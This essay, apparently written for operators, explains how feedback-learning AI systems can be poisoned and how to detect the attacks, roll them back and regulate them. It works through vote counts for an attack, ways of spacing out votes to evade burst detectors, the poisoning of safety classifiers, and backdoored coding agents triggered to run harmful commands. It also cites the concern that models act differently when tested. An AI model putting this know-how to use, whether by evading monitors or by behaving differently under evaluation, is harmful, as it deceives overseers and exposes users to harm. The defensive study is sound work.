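Some systems resist attacks that take little effort, even without any special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) gives an exact test for this resistance. The test covers learners that make a sequence of decisions, in settings where the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next depend linearly on known features.

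The test checks whether any set of false rewards meets three conditions. The attacker's target behaviour must keep its true reward, so that the attacker has nothing to alter once the learner adopts it. The target must also beat every alternative by a positive margin in each situation it leads to, and the false rewards must stay within a size limit. If such rewards exist, an attacker can control any low-regret learner with an average amount of manipulation per round that shrinks towards zero. If they don't, the total manipulation needed for a successful attack is proportional to the number of rounds, even against an ordinary learner.

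An attack can be impossible because options share features. Suppose a learner predicts an article's appeal by multiplying a single weight by the fraction of the article that is about sport. One article is all sport and earns 0.6. The target, which the attacker wants the learner to recommend, is half sport and earns 0.3. If the target's reward stays at 0.3, the weight must be 0.6, so the learner always prefers the all-sport article. False votes against that article lower the weight and therefore both predictions. A learner that kept a separate average for each article would not have this protection.

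Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. They first trained a program to produce a linear approximation of each task. The learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted that the attack would work, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases where the test predicted failure. The test's result for the same task could change with the approximation, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the original task if it isn't linear.

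Resistance in this sense means only that an attack takes a lot of effort. A coalition with a constant share of the votes already puts in effort proportional to the traffic, so it might be able to manage one.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

Most bandit results describe a learner that keeps a separate average for each of a few options. A language model can write an unlimited number of answers, and training on one vote changes the probabilities of many of them. This could help attackers, since their votes on one question can affect answers to others. It could also hinder them, since honest votes on related questions can affect the answers they are targeting.

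A bandit learner usually updates after every reward, so an attacker can respond to its next choice. By contrast, people who vote on a language model's answers have to wait for the next version, and their votes may be only one of several reward signals.

Bandit theory usually treats the average feedback from honest users as fixed, but people's opinions of a chatbot's answers change over time, and each new version gives them different answers to judge. A coalition too small to change today's preferred answer might succeed later if honest users become more evenly divided.

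An attacker's ability to cut off honest votes probably carries over better. If training makes an answer rare, few users will see it, so few can vote for it. UCB eventually returns to a neglected option, but standard preference tuning has no comparable rule, so a suppressed answer might stay rare for longer.

The minimum number of reversed labels doesn't carry over directly to more general models. Yang, Xu and Lai show that in those models the effect of reversing a label depends on the model's current weights, so it is no longer a fixed amount that an operator can divide into the total. Even where the bandit assumptions hold, the ln T growth in the manipulation an attacker needs applies as the number of rounds becomes very large, so an operator can't use it to calculate how many votes an attacker would need this week.

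## How often to check a system that keeps learning

An operator should test a learning system at least as often as hostile users could change it. For most systems, nobody has directly measured how quickly this can happen, but incidents, experiments and engineering accounts provide some timings. In the table, "time to effect" is the time from the first hostile input to the changed behaviour, and a blank means that no figure is public.

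| System | Time to effect | Update period | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant's saved memory | By the next conversation | No update needed | |
| Grok's replies on X | Overnight at most | No update needed | 7 to 13 hours |
| Twitter's trending list | About 5 minutes | 5 minutes | |
| SONA, on Yandex Music | 45 minutes (median, for ordinary feedback) | 10 minutes | |
| Cursor Tab | | 1.5 to 2 hours | |
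| Cursor Composer | | As little as 5 hours | |
| A skill file | 5.6 to 8.3 hours, in a laboratory | | |
| AI search, from one planted web page | Less than 24 hours | | |
| Product and video recommendations | At most 2 or 3 days | | |
| A spam filter | Up to 7 days | 7 days, assumed | |
| Meta's AI characters | | About a month | Within a 7-day A/B test |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | | About 10 weeks | About 3 days |

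No retrained system has a figure in all three columns. The detection column has the most blanks, and all three of its figures come from failures that staff could see without looking for an attack. Twitter's detection delay is unknown, even though its trending list is the best-documented case. Elmas and colleagues warned the company about four years after the first known attack, but someone there may have noticed the attacks much earlier, since Twitter was already removing the accounts.

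The update period alone can also mislead, since SONA's is less than a quarter of its usual time to effect.

### Turning votes into hours

Suppose that a change takes 250 hostile votes, and that an attacker has 50 accounts casting five votes a day each. The accounts deliver the dose in one day. If the system retrains every five hours, the formula T = D / h + W gives:

T = 24 hours + 5 hours = 29 hours

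With monthly retraining, the same votes could wait another 30 days. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger groups.

| Accounts | Time to cast 250 votes | Time to effect with five-hour updates | Longest time to effect with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 days | 5.2 days | 35 days |
| 50 | 24 hours | 29 hours | 31 days |
| 500 | 2.4 hours | 7.4 hours | 30.1 days |

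If a system updates monthly, going from 50 accounts to 500 saves an attacker less than a day out of a month, because the attacker spends nearly all of that time waiting for the update. If it updates every five hours, the same increase cuts the attacker's time by three-quarters. Limiting how fast accounts can vote therefore matters much more for a system that retrains quickly.

The figure of 250 hostile votes comes from a small experiment, and nobody has tested it at production scale. *LLM Hypnosis* varied the number of hostile votes from 0 to 1,000 when planting false financial news. With 250 to 1,000 hostile votes, the model chose the false headline 75% to 87% of the time, up from 34%. The model was small, learned from about 33 votes at a time, and finished training in under an hour on one high-end chip. It only had to choose between two statements, not write an open-ended answer.

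Poisoning a commercial system might take a very different number of examples from 250. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the smallest effective number seems to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model learns from in one step. In one test, poisoned examples taught a model to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the effect disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. In another test, with batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples once there was less than one per batch on average. But 1,500 poisoned examples still had a strong effect among 400,000 clean ones, at an average of only 0.48 per batch. An operator therefore can't find a safe number by scaling 250 to the size of its dataset, or assume that 250 poisoned examples will always be enough to affect a model.

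The training method matters too. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a method with a mathematical guarantee, under which the number of hostile preferences an attacker needs in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. All else equal, an attacker would need ten times as many hostile preferences on a service with 100 times as many users, though the hostile share needed would be a tenth as large.

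The 29-hour estimate also depends on votes adding up across updates. A five-hour cycle would split a day's 250 votes into batches of about 52, each of which trains a different version. If the change required all 250 in one batch, the attacker would need about 240 accounts at the same voting rate, or 50 accounts casting 24 votes a day each. If the last votes just missed one cycle's collection, they could wait nearly ten hours instead of five. I would be surprised if 29 hours were right for any particular product, but it is short enough to rule out weekly testing as the main safeguard for a system on a five-hour cycle.

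### How many tests it takes to notice a change

Suppose a chatbot normally gives bad answers to 1% of an operator's test questions, and hostile feedback raises this to 3%. A test of 100 questions is too small to confirm the change. The operator would expect three bad answers instead of one, but a chatbot that hasn't changed would still give three or more in about 8% of such tests.

Sequential change detection deals with this by combining results as they arrive. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the standard methods, of which the best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score and updates it after every test:

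new score = old score + ln(probability of this result after the change / probability before it)

If the score falls below zero, the program resets it to zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later problem. In the example, a bad answer adds ln(0.03 / 0.01), or 1.10, and a good answer subtracts 0.02. While the true rate of bad answers is 1%, the good answers outweigh the bad ones and the score stays near zero. At 3%, the score tends to climb, and the program raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

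A lower threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately:

tests needed = ln(average number of tests between false alarms) / information per test

The information per test is the average amount by which the score rises once the change has happened. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is 0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or about 0.01316. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 tests, the calculation is:

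11.51 / 0.01316 ≈ 875 tests

To finish the required 875 tests within one five-hour cycle, the operator would have to run 175 an hour. At that rate, a false alarm would occur about every 24 days. Accepting ten times as many false alarms would reduce the tests needed only to 700, because that number depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate.

The size of the change matters far more:

| Rise in the bad-answer rate | Tests needed on average | Tests per hour to finish in five hours |
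|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 80 | 16 |
| From 1% to 3% | 875 | 175 |
| From 1% to 2% | 2,940 | 588 |

When the rise is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to detect it, which favours a patient attacker. The same delay formula appears in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), which studies an adversary who tries to avoid detection.

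After a CUSUM alarm, the last time the score was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began, and so of which checkpoint to suspect.

The 875 is an average, so some changes would take longer to detect. The simple formula also assumes that test results are independent, and asking the same hundred questions repeatedly would give less information than asking new ones. It assumes, too, that the operator knows both rates in advance. If the new rate is unknown, a variant described by Xie and colleagues considers every possible rate and uses the one that fits best, though it usually takes more computing.

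### A change that an average hides

Now suppose attackers change the chatbot's answers on only one topic, which makes up 1% of the test questions. The bad-answer rate on that topic rises from 1% to 21%, but the overall rate only from 1% to 1.2%. Detecting the overall rise would take about 60,600 tests, or more than 14 days at 175 an hour.

A monitor designed to detect a rise to 3% would do even worse. At a true rate of 1.2%, its score still falls on average, so it would raise an alarm only by chance.

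Testing the topic separately takes about 25 questions. Roughly five of the answers would be bad, when the operator would normally expect none. Monitoring 100 topics separately would take about 2,500 tests per cycle, or 500 an hour, which is manageable if a program can judge the answers reliably. Splitting the tests this way doesn't increase the false alarms per test, since each test still counts towards only one score.

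But the operator has to choose the right topics. General exams won't reveal them; the poisoned model's scores in *LLM Hypnosis* barely changed. A sensible list would start with subjects where someone could profit from a change, such as product recommendations, financial news and the security of generated code. It should also cover languages and groups of users that the developer's staff know little about. No list will include everything, so the operator also needs to check incoming feedback for subjects that suddenly attract attention.

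### Checks at each update and between updates

The best time to test new weights is before release, so that users never get a version that fails. A release check need not take five hours, because a computer can run 875 tests in parallel. Jackson and colleagues describe such a check for Composer but don't give the number of tests.

Grading each checkpoint only as pass or fail discards useful evidence. Xie and colleagues point out the same weakness in the Shewhart chart, an early factory quality-control method that judges only the latest result or batch. Five slightly worrying checkpoints in a row could each pass, but a score carried from one checkpoint to the next would rise.

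The operator should compare every checkpoint with the version that last passed a full evaluation, because comparing it only with its predecessor can miss gradual drift. Suppose the bad-answer rate starts at 1% and each new checkpoint raises it by 0.05 percentage points. Each checkpoint looks fine compared with the one before it, but after 40 checkpoints, or a little over eight days on a five-hour cycle, the rate has reached 3%. Oxford AIGI proposes a similar rule, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far.

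Tests that run only when the model is updated miss changes that happen without an update. Grok's behaviour changed when xAI altered the text the model received, and an assistant's behaviour can change when someone plants a sentence in its memory or on a web page it reads. Some checks therefore have to run on a fixed schedule. If a check runs every 24 hours and always catches the problem, a harmful change will last 12 hours on average before detection, and 24 hours at most.

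Putting these considerations together gives a rough schedule:

| How the system changes | At each update | Between updates |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked list refreshes every few minutes | Automatic checks on the activity behind new entries | Hourly review of a sample |
| Training changes the weights every few hours | About 875 general tests, plus 25 on each sensitive topic | Continuous scoring of a sample of live answers |
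| Training changes the weights every month | A larger set of tests, and several days of use by expert testers | Frequent tests in the first few days, then daily ones |
| An agent edits its memory or a skill file | Review of any edit that loosens a rule or adds an unexplained one | Regular searches of the stored text |
| A search tool reads new web pages | The operator doesn't control these updates | The same questions every day, with a comparison of the answers |

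The numbers of tests given here apply only to the changes in the examples, and detecting a smaller rise would take more tests. Slow updates also leave time for people to try the model, and automated tests can't fully replace those trials. After the GPT-4o incident, in which good test results outweighed expert testers' doubts, OpenAI said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and sometimes invite users to try a model before launch.

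Frequent testing creates a problem if the system learns from the tests. Oxford AIGI warns that a model might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe, or become more cautious whenever a conversation resembles a test. Operators can reduce the first risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data. To address the second, they can score a sample of real conversations where privacy rules allow.

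Oxford AIGI also suggests checking the model's internals after every batch of updates to see whether the mechanisms that make it refuse harmful requests are still there. This might reveal damage before the model's answers change, and checking a few dozen known mechanisms could take less work than testing thousands of questions. But according to the essay, suitable tools don't exist yet, because current methods for studying a model's internals assume that the model stays fixed.

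### Catching hostile feedback before training

Checking the feedback can reveal an attack earlier than testing the model, because tests can find a change only after the votes have affected the model. Checking the feedback also doesn't require the operator to guess what the attackers want.

Three signs are worth tracking: votes from new accounts, sudden bursts of votes, and groups of accounts that repeatedly vote the same way on the same subjects. Each needs to be broken down by topic. If a service receives a million votes a day, 250 hostile votes are only 0.025% of the total. But if they all concern a programming library that normally gets ten votes a day, they raise that library's total to 26 times its usual level.

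Attackers can avoid a burst by spreading out their votes. If they add only ten a day, to stay within twice the library's usual traffic, the dose of 250 votes takes 25 days instead of one. A burst detector can be useful even against attackers who know about it, because the delay gives the other checks more chances to work, and honest votes on the same library may outweigh the hostile ones in the meantime.

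The best measurements of burst detection come from Twitter. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* tested a program that counted tweets per minute on a topic and flagged unusual spikes. With nearly complete data, the program caught 98% of the attack tweets, and 98% of the tweets it flagged were part of an attack. A rule that looked for the attackers' odd wording caught 48% in the same data. With a 1% sample of Twitter, the spike-counting program caught 70%, because a sample often contains too few tweets to form a spike. This suggests that an operator, who has every vote and its exact time, is much better placed to detect bursts than an outside researcher.

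The 98% figure probably overstates what an operator could expect elsewhere. The final test covered only 12 trends, and known bots had promoted all of them, so it didn't measure how often the program would mistake a football goal or breaking news for an attack. The bots were also unusually easy to spot. In one February 2023 attack, 200 of them tweeted the same slogan within a minute and took it to the top of Turkey's trending list.

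Finding such accounts doesn't end the attacks. The same study identified 195,116 bots from the 1% sample. Twitter had suspended about 22% of them, and another 19% no longer existed, perhaps because their owners had closed them. Twitter removed bots in large numbers only six or seven times from June 2018 onwards, and the attackers quickly replaced them. Many of the replacements were years-old accounts, so a rule against new accounts wouldn't have stopped them. Many bots also posted only attack tweets, so a detector had little other activity to examine.

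Agreement between accounts is harder to interpret. If the same 50 accounts vote on one obscure library every day, they might belong to an attacker, or to 50 people who use the library at work. Checking whether the accounts joined around the same time, vote at the same times or share payment details could help tell these cases apart. Attackers can make this harder by having their accounts vote honestly on other subjects.

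There is much less evidence about votes on language models. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on finding problems in preference data, notes that most research on poisoning such data demonstrates attacks without systematically exploring detection or repair. It cites one attack that reversed only 0.3% of the labels and got past conventional defences. The modest gain from Meta's troll filter for BlenderBot 3 is one of the few results on real users' votes, but it doesn't show what fraction of a coordinated group the filter would catch. Nobody appears to have published that figure for a commercial chatbot.

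Operators could measure how many hostile votes their filters stop by planting harmless votes from accounts they control and counting how many reach a test copy of the training data. They could vary the number of accounts, their age and the speed of voting to find out which attacks the filters miss. If an attack needs 250 votes to reach the training data, a filter that stopped 90% of hostile votes would force the attackers to cast 2,500. At 250 votes a day, that would take them ten days.

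Operators also need to protect their monitors. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can steer a safety classifier retrained on user submissions by poisoning about 1% of its training data. Operators should therefore have at least one check whose questions and scoring rules only their own staff can change.

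## Rolling back a system that learned from bad feedback

Hostile feedback can leave effects in several parts of a system, and restoring an older model removes only those in the model itself.

| Where the effects are | What the operator has to do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint in use | Restore one from before the hostile feedback | Users keep getting harmful answers |
| The reward model | Restore an earlier one, or retrain it on clean feedback | Harmful answers keep earning high scores, so training brings them back |
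| The feedback log | Delete or block the hostile votes | The next training run learns from them again |
| Memories, skill files and caches | Delete the planted text and any saved answers | Users keep getting the old results from a clean model |
| Content already shown to users | Warn the people who received it | They act on it, and some of it returns as new feedback |

A cache stores answers or lists that a service reuses instead of computing them again. Like memories, caches are separate from the model, so the operator can clean them without retraining it.

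### Why the old behaviour comes back

Suppose attackers cast 250 votes on Monday for answers that recommend an insecure software package. On Tuesday the developer releases a checkpoint trained on those votes, and the chatbot starts recommending the package. On Wednesday staff restore Sunday's checkpoint, and the recommendations stop. But that night's training run starts from Sunday's checkpoint and uses all the feedback logged since then, including the 250 votes. On Thursday the chatbot recommends the package again, although nobody has cast another hostile vote.

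Deleting the votes from the log may not be enough either. If the developer used them to train a reward model, that model will still score the insecure answer too highly, and training against it will push the restored checkpoint back toward that answer. The operator should stop training before restoring anything, and restart it only after cleaning both the log and the reward model. A system that uses each batch of feedback only once won't train on the old votes in the log again, but this helps only if the attackers have stopped voting.

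Honest feedback from the affected period can also be misleading. Suppose fake accounts push a song into a music service's recommendations, and 3,000 real listeners then play it to the end. Deleting the fake plays leaves 3,000 genuine ones that would not have happened without the attack. The operator could exclude plays that began with a recommendation during that period and keep those where the listener searched for the song.

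Rolling back a model doesn't change the answers people have already received. A programmer who accepted insecure code before the rollback still has it afterward. To warn that programmer, the operator needs a record of which checkpoint produced which answers.

### How far back to go

If the operator releases a new checkpoint every five hours and takes 24 hours to detect a problem, it will have released about five harmful checkpoints before the alarm (24 / 5 = 4.8). The restore point has to be older than all of them, and it may have to be much older, because earlier checkpoints may have learned from some of the hostile votes without visibly changing.

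The timeline below uses the attack from the previous section, in which 50 accounts cast 250 votes over 24 hours. Each checkpoint learns from feedback that arrived up to five hours before its release.

| Hours since the first hostile vote | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The operator releases the last clean checkpoint |
| 9, 14, 19 and 24 | Four checkpoints learn from some of the votes but behave normally |
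| 29 | A checkpoint has learned from all 250 votes, and its behaviour changes |
| 34, 39, 44 and 49 | Four more harmful checkpoints follow |
| 53 | The alarm goes off |

Nine checkpoints contain hostile feedback, and the last clean one is 49 hours old when the alarm goes off. If the operator restored the checkpoint from hour 24 because it seemed to behave well, its weights would still reflect about 198 of the 250 hostile votes. If votes add up as the example assumes, the attackers would need only about 52 more to get back to 250, which would take them about five hours.

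Tests can't reliably identify the last clean checkpoint. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The operator should choose a checkpoint to restore based on the data it was trained on as well as its test scores.

Recovering from a slow attack requires a longer archive of checkpoints. If attackers cast ten votes a day for 25 days, the last clean checkpoint will be at least 120 releases old. Keeping every checkpoint for a week and one a day for several months would cover both fast and slow attacks.

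### Preparing before anything goes wrong

The fastest response is usually to add a stopgap instruction to the system prompt, such as telling the chatbot not to recommend a certain package. This takes effect without training, but the preference remains in the weights, and users may find wordings that bring it out. The instruction is mainly useful for limiting harm while staff prepare a rollback.

That rollback will go faster if a tested earlier checkpoint is already running on a few servers. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o, even though it had the weights. The earlier checkpoint also has to work with the current software. For example, even a safe checkpoint may fail if the format of tool calls has changed since its release. In the timeline above, the checkpoint would need to be at least 49 hours old at the time of the alarm, so a version from the day before would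 be too recent.

Records let an operator choose the right checkpoint to restore. For each checkpoint, the operator should store the parent checkpoint, the reward model, the filters in use and the exact batches of feedback. When staff identify 50 hostile accounts, they can look up the first checkpoint trained on feedback from any of them.

Without such records, staff would have to work backwards from a bad answer to the training examples that caused it. A standard method for this, called influence functions, estimates how a model's behaviour would have changed if a given example had counted for more or less in training. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, by Li, Li and colleagues, found that even the most advanced versions of the method could not reliably identify the examples responsible.

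Limiting each account's influence can reduce the damage to undo. If training counted only one vote per account on each topic, the 50 accounts in the example would supply 50 votes instead of 250. But the attackers could get back to 250 votes by adding 200 accounts, and verifying those by text message would cost only about $52 at the average American price that the University of Cambridge found. A limit is more useful if new accounts also have to build up a record before their votes count fully. Even that wouldn't stop attackers like those on Twitter, who used accounts that were years old.

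In a staged release, a small group of users gets each new checkpoint first. If a service has a million users and 5% of them try a checkpoint for 24 hours, a harmful change that staff notice within that time reaches 50,000 people instead of a million. But a five-hour cycle produces about five checkpoints during that trial, so the operator would have to run several trials at once or release only one checkpoint a day to everyone. A small group also produces fewer answers to check, so a rare fault could take longer to find.

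### Holding feedback for 48 hours

A quarantine window keeps new feedback out of training while the operator examines it. If the window is 48 hours and an alarm takes 24 hours to go off, the operator can delete the suspicious votes before they change the model, without having to roll anything back.

Quarantining new votes works only if the operator can detect the attack from the feedback itself, for example from a sudden burst of votes on one topic. Tests of the live model can't reveal the attack, because the quarantined votes haven't affected it yet. An operator could instead train an unreleased copy on the quarantined votes and run the usual tests on that. This would catch some attacks that don't look suspicious in the log, but it would require a second training run in each cycle.

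The quarantine window has to be long enough for the attack to become visible and for staff to respond. In the 250-vote example, the earliest votes leave quarantine at hour 48. If staff block the accounts at hour 36, none of the votes reaches training, but by hour 60 half of them already have. If attackers cast ten votes a day, the window never holds more than about 20 hostile votes, so the operator has to compare them with a longer history to see a pattern.

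Even if nobody notices the attack, quarantine slows it down. The time from the first hostile vote to the changed behaviour rises from 29 hours to 77:

T = 24 hours of voting + 48 hours in quarantine + 5 hours of waiting and training = 77 hours

Honest feedback waits just as long. A correction that could have reached users in five hours now takes at least 53. By then the feedback describes answers from a checkpoint about ten versions old, which is awkward for methods like Cursor's that learn best from the latest version's own output. Developers can partly correct for this by weighting each answer:

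weight = probability that the current model would give the answer / probability that the old model would have given it

The correction weights each answer by how much more or less likely it has become, so an answer that is now half as likely counts half as much. It gets less reliable as the two versions of the model become more different, because a few answers can receive enormous weights. It is unclear how much a coding tool would lose from two-day-old feedback, but the loss probably depends on how quickly the model is changing.

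### Can training remove the poison?

Going back to a clean checkpoint and retraining on clean feedback completely removes the effects of the bad feedback, but if the attack began months ago, it may mean repeating months of training. Machine unlearning, which is meant to take less compute, adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as though it had never seen certain examples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to judge film reviews. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently came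 close to the results of retraining.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal. One attack, meant to make the image classifier worse at everything, cut its accuracy to 70%. The simplest remedy, further training on the clean data, brought accuracy back to 87%, close to the 89% from retraining. But the same remedy typically failed when the poison targeted particular images. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the repair had worked in both cases.

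Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair may not move them all the way back. Poisoned examples also seem to move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on more clean examples does little to reverse the change.

Real operators also won't know every poisoned example. In the experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and deleting 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining from scratch still didn't remove the harm. But one unlearning method removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated examples. *MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack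 and its settings.

The most encouraging result comes from *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026), which studied document-summarising models that attackers had poisoned to produce slanted, toxic or false summaries. Their program used influence functions to find the training examples that most affected the model, checked them for signs of poisoning, such as a negative summary of a positive article, and reversed the training on the suspicious ones. On average, this recovered 85% of the original behaviour, using between a sixth and a quarter of the compute needed for retraining. When attackers adapted their poison to avoid detection, the program still recovered 78% to 82%.

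This is compatible with the failures. The poison made up at least 2.5% of a small dataset, and the program could recognise it partly because the summaries contradicted their articles. Recognising 250 votes among a million would be much harder if each looked like an ordinary opinion about a software package. Recovering 85% of the original behaviour may also not be enough if the remaining 15% includes the harm.

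### Will clean training wash it out?

A system that updates every few hours may recover on its own as honest feedback keeps arriving, but the best evidence, which comes from studies of backdoors, is mixed.

Souly and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data. Later training to follow instructions was much more effective and removed the backdoors they had planted during pretraining.

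*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a less reassuring result for coding agents. The models initially ran a harmful command every time a trigger appeared. Training on clean examples of good work cut this rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on software tasks then left the rates at 20% and 8%. It rewarded the agents for solving problems that never contained the trigger, so it did not penalize the harmful behavior. Composer's training also rewards useful work, so it might be equally poor at removing a hidden behavior, though nobody has tested this on Composer.

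Further training on clean data doesn't always fully remove the effects of poisoning. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a poisoned search component still performed 23 to 30 percentage points worse on triggered questions after as many as 30 passes through clean data.

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't directly train the model to ignore it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor would disappear too. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. After the model also learned to ignore the new trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

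Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even after its behaviour returned to normal. It is unclear whether these traces matter, but they might make the backdoor easier to revive. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a small second dose brought back a backdoor that clean training had apparently removed.

All of these researchers deliberately planted strong backdoors. A preference learned from a few hundred votes may be weaker, and honest votes on the same topic can counteract it, so it might fade faster. The hobbyist's chatbot that one user made racist improved over several months but never recovered completely. An operator who has a clean checkpoint should restore it, and fall back on unlearning or further training if the attack began before the oldest saved checkpoint.

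### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both feedback loops and poisoning, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this problem as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives, as with the song that gained 3,000 real plays. Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data.

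These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit. They will apply later to AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

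Article 15 doesn't set a quarantine window, a maximum update frequency or a minimum number of saved checkpoints. It also leaves out most of the systems that hostile users are known to have steered, because trending lists, music recommenders and general chatbots don't usually count as high-risk. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be monitored after release, and its preamble gives systems that continue to learn as one reason.

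In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific procedure for medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but it can get certain future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that reads X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners if accuracy on a fixed test stays above a certain level. The EU's AI Act similarly doesn't treat changes as a substantial modification if the developer specified them in the original assessment.

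This approach suits changes that a developer can foresee. Nobody can list everything that public votes might teach a chatbot, but a plan could still specify the tests that every checkpoint must pass, the kinds of feedback that training may use, and the conditions for a rollback.

### Proposals for models that never stay still

Many rules for AI assume a finished product. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that audits and thresholds based on a model's original training become less informative if use can change its abilities. He also gives an example in which responsibility becomes unclear. A developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurance. An insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally makes it discriminate, though the agent probably knows the least about how to prevent this.

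Detailed update logs, which Oxford AIGI proposes making compulsory, would at least help establish what happened. An operator would need much the same records for a rollback. The logs could also contain a lot of private information, since what a model learned from its users partly reveals what those users did. Wilf-Townsend has a similar worry about continuous monitoring of individual users' models.

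Oxford AIGI's proposed limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state depends on how the operator measures drift. A limit on the average change in answers could miss an attack on one topic, just as an overall test score can, so sensitive topics would need their own limits.

Oxford AIGI also wants evaluation reports to state how long they remain valid. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a report that took two weeks to write would describe a model 67 checkpoints old. A short expiry date would make it obvious that the report was out of date, but running full evaluations frequently would be expensive. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI agents that learn on the job, warns that agents with long memories will be especially hard to test, because evaluators can't easily recreate months of connected experience before release.

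Oxford AIGI also suggests keeping the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn. This would make rollback much simpler, but current language models don't have that kind of separation. A more practical suggestion in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is to repeat a little of the model's original character training before each daily release. The experiments by Williams and colleagues are a reason for caution, since adding safety examples to every round improved their model's test scores much more than its behaviour.

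### The case against slowing down

Delaying updates to protect users from bad feedback also delays the improvements that good feedback would bring. If a new checkpoint starts deleting files by mistake, users will complain at once, and a system on a five-hour cycle could learn to stop the same day. With a 48-hour quarantine, it would keep deleting files for at least two more days unless staff stepped in. Slow updates can also make each release riskier, because more changes arrive together and it is harder to tell which one caused a problem.

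Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues more broadly for systems that learn from use. When a deployed system can't learn, staff fix each failure individually and the same kind of mistake eventually returns. The article predicts that companies will first adopt saved memories and revised instructions, with a person approving changes, because these are easier to inspect and reverse than new weights.

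The objection is strong if every change has to move at the same speed, but an operator can use different speeds. Staff can immediately release an urgent repair that they wrote themselves or based on examples from trusted testers, provided it passes the usual tests. They can also go back to an earlier checkpoint without waiting for feedback. Only changes learned from the public need to wait, and the wait can depend on what an attacker could gain. Two days is reasonable for changes to a chatbot's advice about which software to install or which shares to buy, while a few hours would probably do for changes to its use of emojis.
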